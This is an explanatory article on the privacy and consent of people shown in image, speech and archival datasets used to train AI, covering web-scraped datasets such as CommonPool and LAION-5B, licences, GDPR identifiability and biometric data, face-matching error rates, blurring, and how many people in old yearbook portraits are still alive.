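# Privacy and consent of people shown in image, audio and archival datasets used to train AI

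## How pictures and recordings of people become training data

Developers build face recognition systems, speech transcribers and picture generators from very large collections of photographs, videos and voice recordings. Many of these show or record identifiable people going about their lives, such as getting married, applying for a visa or walking to class. Often nobody asked them for permission to use the material to train AI, and they have no easy way to find out that it was used. What they were owed beforehand and what they can still demand depends on privacy law, copyright, research ethics and the practices of the websites and archives that hold the material, and these four often conflict.

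A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a developer builds a model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the process. Most current AI uses neural networks, which are mathematical functions controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. The developer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For face recognition, the examples are pictures sorted by person, and the network learns to convert each face into a list of numbers (a face template), so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. For a picture generator, the examples are pictures paired with captions. The finished model is the set of weights, without the pictures. Developers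 want it to learn patterns that apply to new cases, but it sometimes memorises examples as well.

### One photograph, from camera to model

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, imagine an events photographer, Jordan, who uploads a portfolio of weddings, birthday parties and concerts to the photo-sharing site Flickr. A picture from that portfolio of a child at a family birthday would probably follow the steps that Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe for CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images. They also found passport and credit card numbers in the dataset.

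1. Jordan takes the picture. The child is the *data subject*, the person whom the picture shows. Jordan, who made it, normally owns the copyright.
2. An *uploader* puts it online. Here that is Jordan again, but it could as well be a grandparent or a school. The *site host* runs the website and sets the terms on which outsiders may copy from it.
3. A crawler, a program that moves from link to link and saves what it finds, copies the page into a web archive. CommonPool relies on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web in snapshots, and on its snapshots from 2014 to 2022.
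4. A *dataset curator* extracts the image's address and the text attached to it, downloads the image, and filters out duplicates and unwanted material. CommonPool's curators downloaded 16.8 billion images before this last cut.
5. The curator publishes a table of addresses, captions and technical details, without the images. A *distributor*, in this case the platform Hugging Face, hosts the table.
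6. A *developer* downloads the table, runs a script that fetches each picture from its original address, and trains a model on the haul.

From the crawler onwards, nobody in the chain has any contact with the child or with Jordan. Publishing links instead of pictures also lets a curator disclaim responsibility. Hong and colleagues recount that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of over five billion image links from the German nonprofit LAION, one of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". Taking the picture off the website stops later developers from fetching it but doesn't remove copies already made. Scheuerman and colleagues note that researchers tend to download a dataset once and never check whether the originals have been removed.

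Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) describes 190 photographs of Australian children that the group found through links in the LAION-5B dataset after reviewing fewer than 0.0001 percent of its entries. Schools had uploaded some of the photographs, and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. A few had been online for a decade before the dataset existed. One shows two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, and its caption gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool. LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and pledged to remove them. The figure of 190 is a minimum, and the total can't be estimated from it because Human Rights Watch does not present the entries it reviewed as a random sample.

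### The photographer's licence and the person in the picture

Jordan may have attached a Creative Commons licence, a standard public notice that lets anyone reuse a work on conditions such as crediting its author. People who build datasets have often treated such a licence as all the permission they need, but it gives only the copyright owner's permission. Creative Commons, which writes the licences, explained in *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?* (2021) that a licence to reuse a photo does not include permission to use the likenesses of other people in it. Its newer *CC License Guidance* likewise describes the licences as copyright tools, which cannot govern uses that copyright does not cover.

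There is one wrinkle. Under these licences the licensor also agrees not to assert their own privacy and publicity rights against people who reuse the work. So a person who licenses a selfie has given up something as its subject too. The child at the party has given up nothing, because the child licensed nothing. (Nor did anyone consult the people in the million Flickr photographs that IBM drew on for face recognition research.)

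Copyright can even work against the person pictured. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that if the child's parents want the picture out of circulation and Jordan does not, copyright law favours Jordan. The dataset then has its own licence, in addition to the picture's. CommonPool's curators released it under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use, but that licence covers only the table of image addresses, not the images themselves. A developer can therefore comply with every licence without having permission from anyone in the pictures.

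At least one collector of the 1990s warned users about consent. A page at Czech Technical University offers the collector's set of 7,900 face pictures of 395 people. The collector did not hold signed releases from all of them and believed that the right to publish the images remained with the people depicted.

### Five routes into a dataset

Web crawling is only one way that pictures and recordings of people become training data. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a historical survey of face datasets, gives examples of five ways this happens.

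In a posed session, the collector invites people in, explains the project and has them sign a form. The best-known case is FERET (Face Recognition Technology). A counterdrug office of the US Department of Defense sponsored the programme to help security, intelligence and police staff identify people automatically. A team directed from George Mason University photographed 1,199 people in 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996. The sessions produced 14,126 images and the whole programme cost over $6.5 million, according to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute that now keeps the collection.

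*FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) reprints the release form, which is a few short paragraphs long. Participation was voluntary, the university promised to keep identities confidential by using coded tags, and participants accepted that their pictures might appear in research reports. They learned that the research concerned automated face recognition. The form doesn't mention the military sponsor, the intended police uses, the passing of pictures to other laboratories, or how to withdraw. By May 1996 more than 50 researchers had access. The Army restricted distribution to the United States because of legal doubts about people's rights to their facial images, and NIST has researchers sign an agreement not to copy the database or pass it on. FERET is the usual example of careful early practice, and access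 to the images was controlled, but the form is a limited record of what participants agreed to.

A second way to collect images is to film people in public places, without recruiting anyone to pose. Scheuerman and colleagues count ten such datasets among the 125 they examined, with footage from a train station, an office and three college campuses, including Duke University's. Raji and Fried describe recording people in a café, on a school campus or in a public square as "a more subversive photo shoot".

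Jordan's picture was collected by web scraping. *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (Harvey, 2022) traces the use of this method in face recognition to researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who wrote software to collect faces and names from Yahoo News between 2002 and 2004. An expanded version of their dataset appeared in 2007 as Labeled Faces in the Wild, with over 13,000 images. The researchers used no consent forms and paid no photography fees, and by Harvey's account the people pictured knew nothing about the dataset.

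A platform can also use its own users' pictures. In 2014 Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace, the first face recognition model to come close to human performance, on four million profile images of more than 4,000 people. Scrapers can argue that they have no way to reach the people in their pictures, but a social network can contact its users through their accounts.

Finally, an institution can hand over its files. In April 2016, the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory wrote to a researcher who wanted to test biometric software on tattoo pictures that other agencies had gathered in the course of their work. The letter, *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-16-0018* (Romine, 2016), reports that NIST's Human Subjects Protection Office had decided the project was not human subjects research. The papers the office reviewed included a data transfer agreement with the Tennessee Department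 of Corrections. American rules on the consent of research participants apply only to human subjects research, so an agreement between two agencies was enough, and the people with the tattoos had no part in it.

### From signed forms to scraping

Raji and Fried's survey covers 133 datasets from 1976 to 2019, with 145 million images of 17.7 million people. The average dataset held about 2,000 images before 1996, 11,000 in the decade or so after FERET, 46,000 between Labeled Faces in the Wild and DeepFace, and 2.6 million after that. (A single collection, Celeb 500k, supplies about a third of all the images.)

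Researchers turned to pictures from the web partly for technical reasons. Posed pictures were expensive, and systems built on them failed when the light changed or somebody put on glasses. Web pictures were cheap and had the variety of poses and expressions that researchers lacked. DeepFace then showed how much a neural network could gain from millions of examples, more than any photo studio could supply. Reports on the early photo shoots often mention the sitters' consent; the organisers of a 2000 government test, for example, recorded that their subjects were unpaid volunteers who had been briefed on the purpose. Raji and Fried conclude that obtaining consent became unmanageable with scraped collections. To add young faces to Labeled Faces in the Wild, one team searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "kid", and the survey found that datasets of children rarely involved even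 the parents' consent.

The first computer experiment in face recognition, in 1964, used a book of police mugshots, so the field did not start out relying on consent. Signed consent forms are still in use today. Hochschule Darmstadt's *Participant Information and Consent Form* (2025) asks volunteers for explicit consent to a new face dataset and tells them what it is for, including the detection of "morphing" attacks, in which someone blends two faces into one passport photo. Scraping dominates the survey's datasets when they are counted by images, but not when they are counted by people. About 14.4 million of the survey's 17.7 million subjects come from one NIST test collection, and NIST's tests have drawn on government files such as visa photographs. The survey covers only still pictures in datasets that were accessible online, so it leaves out any that companies kept private.

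Speech and video datasets also came to rely on the internet, somewhat later than image datasets. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. Speech researchers once relied mainly on telephone platforms, audiobooks and recordings made with participants. Since 2018 internet video has displaced all three, and YouTube now accounts for nearly a million hours in each medium, against less than 100,000 for the next largest source. Dataset licences tend to omit restrictions attached to the source material. They limit commercial use for 26 percent of the speech hours, while the sources limit it for 78 percent.

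The most direct evidence about the people shown comes from Scheuerman and colleagues, who searched the papers, websites and licences of 125 computer vision datasets for any mention of them. About four in five datasets include ordinary people, as opposed to celebrities or politicians. Two mention consent, but only the makers of FACEBOOK100 had asked people in the pictures. They asked 50 people, and it is unclear whether the friends who also appear had agreed. The makers of the other dataset, Flickr1024, had asked the copyright holders. Three datasets offer a way to have pictures removed, and two of those offer it to copyright owners. Restrictions on users mostly protect the makers. Forty-eight datasets forbid commercial use, while three forbid uses that would violate the subjects' privacy or otherwise wrong them. Twenty-two datasets reuse material from earlier ones, so the same face can appear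 in several collections with different terms and purposes.

Two in 125 is not the rate of consent in computer vision as a whole. The sample was limited to datasets built from public material, which excludes posed sessions, and 37 of the 125 were chosen because they were famous, controversial or already studied. The researchers also relied on documents, so they could have missed cases where a curator asked permission without recording it. But people trying to find out whether they are in a dataset have only the same documents.

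### Personal data and controllers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A photograph or voice recording can be personal data regardless of who owns the copyright. The legal duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how the data are used.

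In a posed session the controller is usually easy to name. In the consent form for its biometric recording sessions, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI, 2023) names itself as the controller and promises not to pass the recordings to companies, research institutes or its own other divisions. If another project needs such data, the office will hold separate sessions and ask for separate consent.

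There is no such single party to contact about Jordan's picture. The site host, the web archive, the curator and the developer each decide something about why and how it is used, and each may be a controller for its own part. A curator who publishes only links can still be a controller, because the definition depends on who makes those decisions, not who stores the pictures. All of this applies only if the picture is personal data. There is little dispute that the picture of the two boys at the mural is, since the caption names them. Most pictures come without a name, and whether the law covers those depends on what counts as identifiable.

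## When a person in a picture or recording is identifiable

A person can be identifiable in a picture that doesn't name them. Article 4 of the GDPR covers anyone whom others can identify "directly or indirectly", whether from a name, a number, a location or some feature of their body or social life. Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the test includes every means of identification that the controller or anybody else is "reasonably likely" to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

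National privacy regulators take common guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of live camera footage of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The suit and the dog together identify that person, without a name or a face. (These guidelines are a draft, and the public consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, as the law blog Inside Privacy reported in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).)

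Data can count as anonymous even if some chance of identification remains, as long as that chance is insignificant in practice. The EDPB warns against relying on the argument that nobody has a motive to identify the people in the pictures, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It also does not treat a contractual ban, such as a licence that forbids users to identify anyone, as a ban in law, and gives it weight only as a supplement to technical measures. Anonymous data become personal data again once identification gets easy enough, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper.

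### Data that one holder can link to a person and another cannot

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to submit written comments on whether they should get compensation. It gave each comment a random code that only the board could trace back to a person, and in 2019 it passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that the board's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The board replied that the data it had sent was not personal.

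The board had *pseudonymised* the comments by replacing the commenters' identities with codes and keeping the key separately. The court rejected the view that such data are always personal for everyone. They were personal for the board, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by cross-checking with other information.

The court limited what a holder can gain from this. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when the controller collects them, so it depends on what the controller can link at that moment. The board therefore owed that duty whatever Deloitte was able to do. And if a holder passes coded data to others who may have the means to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for whatever those others do next. (The case arose under the sister regulation for EU institutions,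 which the court reads in the same way as the GDPR.)

Suppose that Jordan, the events photographer, gives a university laboratory a set of party pictures with codes in place of the clients' names. Jordan has the client list, so the pictures remain personal data for Jordan. If the laboratory works on Jordan's instructions, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the laboratory too. If it works independently, their status depends on whether it could identify the guests by other means. That would be hard with short comments on bank compensation, but it is often easy with clear photographs, because the faces remain in the files and probably appear elsewhere online.

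It is even harder to argue that a public dataset is anonymous. The EDPB wants curators to consider whether anyone who will have access could identify the people in it. It cites a case about a press release in which the court had to consider what investigative journalists could find out, not only ordinary readers. A curator may be unable to name anyone in CommonPool, but publishing it gives the data to people who can. Under the court's reasoning, that makes the data personal for the curator as well. The EDPB adds that if some people in a dataset are identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder handles the anonymous part separately.

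EU lawmakers may still change the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 adding to Article 4 that information is not necessarily personal for one holder merely because another holder can identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, and took that position into negotiations on the final text. The Commission's wording would probably change little for pictures on the open web, because anybody can fetch and search them.

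### From photograph to face template

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, but it isn't automatically *biometric data*, which the GDPR restricts much more tightly when the purpose is to identify someone. Article 4 defines biometric data as data that result from "specific technical processing" of bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm unique identification. Recital 51 applies this definition to photographs. The UK version, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, covers them only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, gives the example of extracting facial features from a picture to measure them.

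So the file that Jordan uploads is personal data, and the face template that a developer computes from it is biometric data. Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool, call every unblurred face image they found biometric data, which goes further than Recital 51 does. Software that only draws a box around a face probably doesn't produce biometric data either, since the box shows where a face is and not whose it is. (BIPA, the biometric privacy law of Illinois, has its own definition, based on scans of face geometry.)

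To compute a template, the software finds the face, crops it out, and rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts the crop into the template, which often has several hundred numbers. No single number stands for the nose or the chin. As vectors, templates of the same person point in similar directions.

A common measure of this is *cosine similarity*. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of the two lists multiplied together. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares.) A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they have no direction in common. With lists of only three numbers, three pictures might give:

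- a child at a birthday party: (2, 1, 2)
- the same child in a school photograph: (1, 2, 2)
- a different child: (2, −2, 1)

Each list has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The two pictures of the same child score (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The party picture and the picture of the other child score (2×2 − 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44. If the developer sets the match threshold at 0.7, the software accepts the first pair and rejects the second. At 0.9 it would miss the true match, and at 0.4 it would wrongly match the party picture to the other child.

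### How false matches grow with the search

Any workable threshold lets through a few pairs of strangers who look alike. The *false match rate*, *p*, is the share of all pairs of strangers that pass the threshold. If someone compares one face with *N* pictures of other people, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *p*. The table assumes that *p* is one in a million, and its last column also assumes that the comparisons are independent.

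| Pictures searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost certain |

A face recognition system that almost never errs when comparing two pictures can still return mostly wrong matches when it searches a large dataset. Hong and colleagues tested a face detector on a random sample of CommonPool, and it flagged about a quarter of the images, which would be about 3.2 billion in the full dataset. Even if each image had only one face, searching them all for one person at a false match rate of one in a million would return about 3,200 strangers along with any true matches. A threshold strict enough to lower the rate to one in a billion would cut that to about three strangers, but it would also miss more pictures of the person. Actual error rates vary because siblings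 and twins match each other far more often than the average pair does, and poor pictures cause both false matches and missed ones.

The EDPB counts someone as identified when the result is accurate enough, and the searcher confident enough, to single the person out and treat them differently. Certainty isn't required, but a list of 3,200 candidates doesn't meet this standard. A caption that names the town the picture comes from can make a face search reliable, even if the name would identify nobody by itself. If the searcher then compares the face with only 10,000 local pictures, the expected number of false matches drops to 0.01.

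### Voices, captions and places

Voiceprints work in the same way. A network converts a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that reflects the speaker's voice and, ideally, not the words or the microphone. The software compares two lists using cosine similarity or a similar score and applies a threshold, and false matches increase with the number of voices searched. The GDPR's definition of biometric data covers physiological and behavioural characteristics as well as physical ones, so a voiceprint extracted from a recording is biometric data, while the recording itself is personal data if the speaker is recognisable. Disguising the voice prevents a voice match, but the words still identify a speaker who gives their name or mentions their street.

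Pictures also carry identifying information outside the face, such as the caption that named the two boys at the mural. Cameras and phones often save details such as the time, the owner's name and the coordinates of the place in the image file, and many people don't know that these go online with the picture. Hong and colleagues found location tags on 102,000 images in their sample of CommonPool and re-read a random 5,000 of them. Of these, 28.6 percent gave a precise latitude and longitude, which suggests about 29,000 such images in the sample and 29 million in the whole dataset. About 6 percent of the precisely located images also had a full name. The name may be the photographer's rather than that of the person shown, but for a family picture taken at home, either name could lead to the household.

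Uniforms, tattoos, house fronts and shop signs can also narrow down who a person is. The effort of combining such clues used to protect people from being identified, but the EDPB notes that AI may now reduce the time it takes to gather scattered public information.

### What the CommonPool audit found

The audit by Hong and colleagues is the most detailed account of how much identifying material a scraped dataset can contain. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion entries, so each item they found represents about a thousand in the full dataset.

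The researchers used one program to read any text inside the images and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag names, card numbers and similar details in that text and in the captions. Many of Presidio's flags were wrong, so the researchers inspected flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm. They searched mainly in English and couldn't check everything the software flagged, so their totals are minimums.

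An audit of the CommonPool dataset confirmed that it contains images of passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, birth certificates and credit cards, some with the holder's name and security code. The audit doesn't estimate how common such images are. One social security number appeared in a military document posted from a social media account in the holder's name. CommonPool's copy came from another site, so deleting the post would not have removed it.

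The researchers do give an estimate for résumés. A keyword search produced 3,770 hits, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Discarding those that were illegible, irrelevant or obviously fake left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. That left 168 résumés. Many of these included a phone number or an address, and some included a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

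The researchers also found 142 entries that gave a person's full name alongside their race, religion or sexual orientation, and the images in 139 of them showed a face. One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The picture came from a news article for which the student had given an interview.

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, using boxes that a detector called SCRFD drew in advance. For their audit, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition reported a face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false alarms.

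| What the researchers counted | Images searched | Confirmed | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people they could find online | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with a human face and no blurring at all | 100,000 | 854 | 100 to 119 million |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which account for sampling error but not for anything the software missed. The second row counts images, not people, and most of the faces in it are smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). Many would be hard to recognise from the face alone. But of the 854 images, 155 came with a location, 52 came with a name, and 48 showed a child clearly under 13.

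The true number is probably higher, since Rekognition misses faces too. The estimate also leaves out about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found at least one face but Rekognition found more. But SCRFD flagged about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, so the blurring covers most pictures with faces. In April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links in the larger sample no longer worked, so a new user could not download everything the estimate covers.

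### How far blurring protects people

Better detectors would shrink the gap that the audit found, and blurring faces has little effect on how well models perform. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, and people often appear in them by accident. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues obscured the faces and trained several networks on the altered pictures. Overall accuracy at recognising objects fell by one percentage point at most. CommonPool's curators also got similar performance with and without blurring. These experiments show that blurred pictures are still useful for training, but they did not test whether anyone could still identify the people.

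People can sometimes be recognised in pictures even when their faces are blurred or hidden. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained networks on blurred and pixelated faces of known people, and the networks learned to recognise them. In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Oh and colleagues hid people's heads in photographs from social media. With a handful of tagged pictures per person, their system could recognise some of them from the rest of the image. Both methods need labelled pictures of the target, so a platform or an acquaintance with tagged albums could pick out a blurred person, but the studies don't show that a stranger could name any blurred face. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether people in CommonPool could be recognised this way.

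CommonPool's face blurring protects people less than blurring could. Users can turn it off with a setting, and anyone who wants to extract the faces can find them using the same boxes that mark where the script should blur. Because CommonPool consists of links to images, anyone with a blurred copy can usually get the unblurred original.

Under the EDPB's draft, data are safely anonymous if no record is unique to one person, nobody can link a record with other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about that person from it. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. A blurred CommonPool picture with its caption and address fails the second if the original is still online. An archive that blurs its pictures, removes the captions and location tags, and gives no way to find the originals comes much closer to meeting the criteria.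 It would still have to check for people who are recognisable from other details, like the man with the suit and the dog.

### The bystander

A photo of a child at a birthday party might also show a woman walking past the window. She didn't pose, may not have noticed the camera, and isn't known by name to anyone at the party. Hasan, Crandall and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks*, define a *bystander* as someone who is not important to the meaning of a photo, for instance because they just happened to be in view. They consider it infeasible to get consent from everybody in a crowded place. Google Street View avoids the problem by blurring everyone, but doing that to a party photo would ruin it.

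Researchers tried to have software distinguish bystanders from the subjects of a picture, so that it could obscure only the bystanders. Human raters first labelled people in photographs from Flickr, and the researchers then trained a classifier on cues such as whether a person seemed to be posing. The classifier was right 93 percent of the time when all the raters agreed and 80 percent when only two thirds of them did. Some of the errors arose because people themselves disagree about who counts as a bystander.

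The GDPR makes no such distinction. A picture of a person relates to that person, however small they are in it, so the woman at the window is a data subject if somebody is reasonably likely to be able to identify her. Jordan probably can't, but a developer with face recognition software might if her face is large and sharp enough, and a neighbour could from her coat, the street and the time of day. The EDPB lists neighbours among the people whose knowledge may count, but only if they are reasonably likely to get access to the data or to help someone who does. She may well be anonymous if a laboratory keeps the picture locked away with no caption or location, but that is much harder to argue if the picture is in a public dataset with a link to the original.

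Her legal status may also make little practical difference to her. The named child already brings the picture under the GDPR, so the controller has duties whether or not she is identifiable. But the court in the bank case accepted that an organisation cannot owe duties that require identifying someone if it has no way to do so. To find out whether she is in the dataset, the curator would generally have to compute a face template for her and for everyone else in it. That would create biometric data about millions of people who now appear only in photographs.

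## Living, dead and unknown subjects

People shown in a dataset have rights under the GDPR only while they are alive. Article 4 uses the term "natural person" and doesn't mention death. The limit comes from Recital 27, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, which excludes the dead and lets member states make their own rules about them. Recitals are not binding in themselves, but regulators follow this one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's definition of personal data, reprinted in *The HIDDEN Toolkit for Historians navigating GDPR, ethical considerations and big data* (Redmond and Shalvey, 2026), covers only living people.

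American research rules also exclude the dead. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, defines a human subject as "a living individual" whom a researcher deals with directly or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. The rule therefore requires neither consent nor ethics board review for a project that uses only pictures of dead people. Living people may also fall outside the rule, because a picture that anybody can look up may not count as private.

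### Why privacy law stops at death

People exercise most GDPR rights by making requests, such as asking a controller what it holds about them, objecting to a use or withdrawing consent. The dead can't make requests, so lawmakers who want to protect them have to decide who acts for them and what happens when relatives disagree.

A law that covered the dead would also apply to much of what historians and genealogists read. The GDPR applies to archives and historical research, but Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 158 UK GDPR* and The DPO Centre's *Recital 160* both state that it does not apply to dead people. Redmond and Shalvey point out that digitised censuses and identity registers help people trace their families and establish descent when their citizenship is in dispute.

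The limit can work against relatives too. One case in the Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Access Request Complaints* concerns a person whose parents were both dead and who wanted the medical records of a sibling who had died in infancy many years before. The commission explained that the GDPR doesn't cover the records of the dead, so the organisation that held them could decide whether to release them.

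Some countries protect personal data for a limited time after death. Estonia protects adults' data for ten years after death and minors' data for twenty, according to University of Tartu guidance. During that time, a controller still needs a legal basis for using the data. Denmark also applies its data protection law for ten years after death. According to White & Case's *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*, a survey of national laws, fourteen European countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, have added no rules on dead people's data to the GDPR.

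Other laws may give the dead some protection. Germany's statute on portraits requires relatives' consent to publish a person's picture for ten years after the person's death. In the United States, the federal health privacy rule covers a patient's records for 50 years after death, but it doesn't bind most archives, because it applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors.

If a child in one of Jordan's party pictures had died in 2010, Estonian law would protect the picture until 2030. In Germany, data protection law would have stopped covering the child in 2010, and the parents' say over publication would have ended in 2020.

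### When nobody knows whether the subject is alive

A custodian who knows a person's name can look for a death record. Most people in old photographs are unnamed, so custodians have to work from dates, generally in one of two ways.

A *closure period* keeps a whole set of records closed for a fixed number of years, regardless of who appears in them. The US National Archives opens census returns 72 years after the census, and it opened the 1950 returns in April 2022. Britain keeps its census returns closed for 100 years.

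A *presumption of death* is based on a known or assumed date of birth. British archivists commonly assume a lifespan of 100 years. If they don't know someone's age, they assume an adult was 16 when the record was made and a child was newborn. An adult of unknown age in a photograph from 1935 would therefore be presumed dead from 2019, and a child from 2035. Jaillant and Aske, in *AI and Medical Images*, likewise treat any document from the past 100 years as possibly showing living people. They note that many libraries put such material online anyway and take it down if somebody complains.

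Both methods are easy to apply because neither needs information about the particular person. How often they are wrong depends on how long people live, which can be estimated reasonably well from official life tables.

### The chance that someone in an old photograph is alive

*Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100* (Bell and Miller, 2005) lists how many of every 100,000 people born in the US survive to each age, for every tenth birth year. The chance that a 17-year-old in an old photograph is alive in 2026 is the number who survive to the age that person would be in 2026, divided by the number who survive to 17.

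A girl who was 17 in 1965 was born in 1948 and would be 78 in 2026. In the table for women born in 1950, 96,510 reach 17 and 64,867 reach 78, so 67.2 percent of those who reach 17 also reach 78. The table for 1940 gives 61,148 / 94,281, or 64.9 percent. Since 1948 is eight tenths of the way from 1940 to 1950, her chance of being alive in 2026 is 0.8 × 67.2 + 0.2 × 64.9, or about 66.7 percent.

The same method gives the other figures in this table. The last column assumes equal numbers of men and women.

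| Aged 17 in | Age in 2026 | Men alive | Women alive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 108 | 0.003% | 0.027% | 0.015% |
| 1965 | 78 | 54% | 67% | 60% |
| 1995 | 48 | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The person in a portrait from 1935 has about a one in 6,500 chance of still being alive, so a curator can reasonably treat them as dead. A curator should assume that the person in a portrait from 1995 is alive. For a portrait from 1965, either assumption would often be wrong.

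By the same tables, the 72-year rule for the census does not work as a presumption of death. When the 1950 returns became public, about 70 percent of the Americans listed in them as babies were still alive, and so were about 22 percent of those listed as 17-year-olds. The hundred-year presumption is much more reliable, since only about 1.2 percent of people born in 1926 who lived to 17 reach 100. A custodian who applies it to thousands of pictures will still misclassify some living people as dead, nearly all of them very old and most of them women.

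### How many people in the yearbook dataset are living

To build the dataset in *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) downloaded 949 American high school yearbooks from the Internet Archive and library websites. The yearbooks contained 154,976 portraits of pupils in their final year. Software cropped the faces and discarded those not looking at the camera, which left 37,921 portraits from 1905 to 2013.

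Ginosar and colleagues presented the collection as a resource for historians. They used it to follow hairstyles and measure how much people smiled in each decade, and they trained a network to guess the year of a portrait. Other researchers then made it a standard test for AI. *Wild-Time* (2022) trains models on portraits up to 1970 to guess whether a pupil is male or female, then tests them on later portraits. It adds that the portraits could help train other systems that analyse faces. *Drift Happens* (2026) still uses the collection.

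*Wild-Time* counts the portraits from 1930 onwards in five-year periods. The estimate below applies the survival method to the middle year of each period and combines the results into larger groups. The 732 portraits from before 1930 show people who would now be at least 114.

| Year of portrait | Portraits | Estimated living in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–1929 | 732 | 0 | 0% |
| 1930–1949 | 7,164 | 130 | 2% |
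| 1950–1969 | 8,586 | 3,920 | 46% |
| 1970–1989 | 10,618 | 9,100 | 86% |
| 1990–2013 | 10,821 | 10,500 | 97% |
| All | 37,921 | 23,650 | 62% |

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Every pupil was 17. If they were all 18, the total would fall by about one percentage point.
- Each portrait shows a different person.
- Women make up 53.4 percent of every period, which is their share of the whole dataset.
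- The pupils died at the national rate for their sex and year of birth. This probably makes the estimate too low for the early decades. Ginosar and colleagues note that fewer than a tenth of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, and those who did were probably better off and longer-lived than average.
- The death rates that Bell and Miller projected for the years after 2001 were right. They could not have foreseen the COVID-19 pandemic, so this may make the estimate slightly too high.

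None of this is likely to change the main result that most people in the dataset are still alive. Even if everyone in the portraits from before 1970 had died, the roughly 19,600 survivors from later years, many of them now in middle age, would still be more than half of the people in the dataset. Yearbooks usually print names next to portraits, and these yearbooks came from public websites, so somebody could probably match many of the cropped faces to names.

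A curator could try to keep only portraits of people who have died. Under the hundred-year presumption, that would mean keeping portraits up to 1943, at most 15 percent of the dataset, but about a dozen of the people in them would probably still be alive. Each person in the 1,515 portraits from 1935 to 1939 has well under a one in a thousand chance of being alive. But the group is large enough that the expected number of survivors is about one, so at least one person is more likely than not still living.

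The GDPR would not normally apply to an American laboratory that uses American yearbooks. For a European laboratory, the living people in a dataset that also includes dead people can make the whole dataset personal data.

### Pictures of the dead that concern the living

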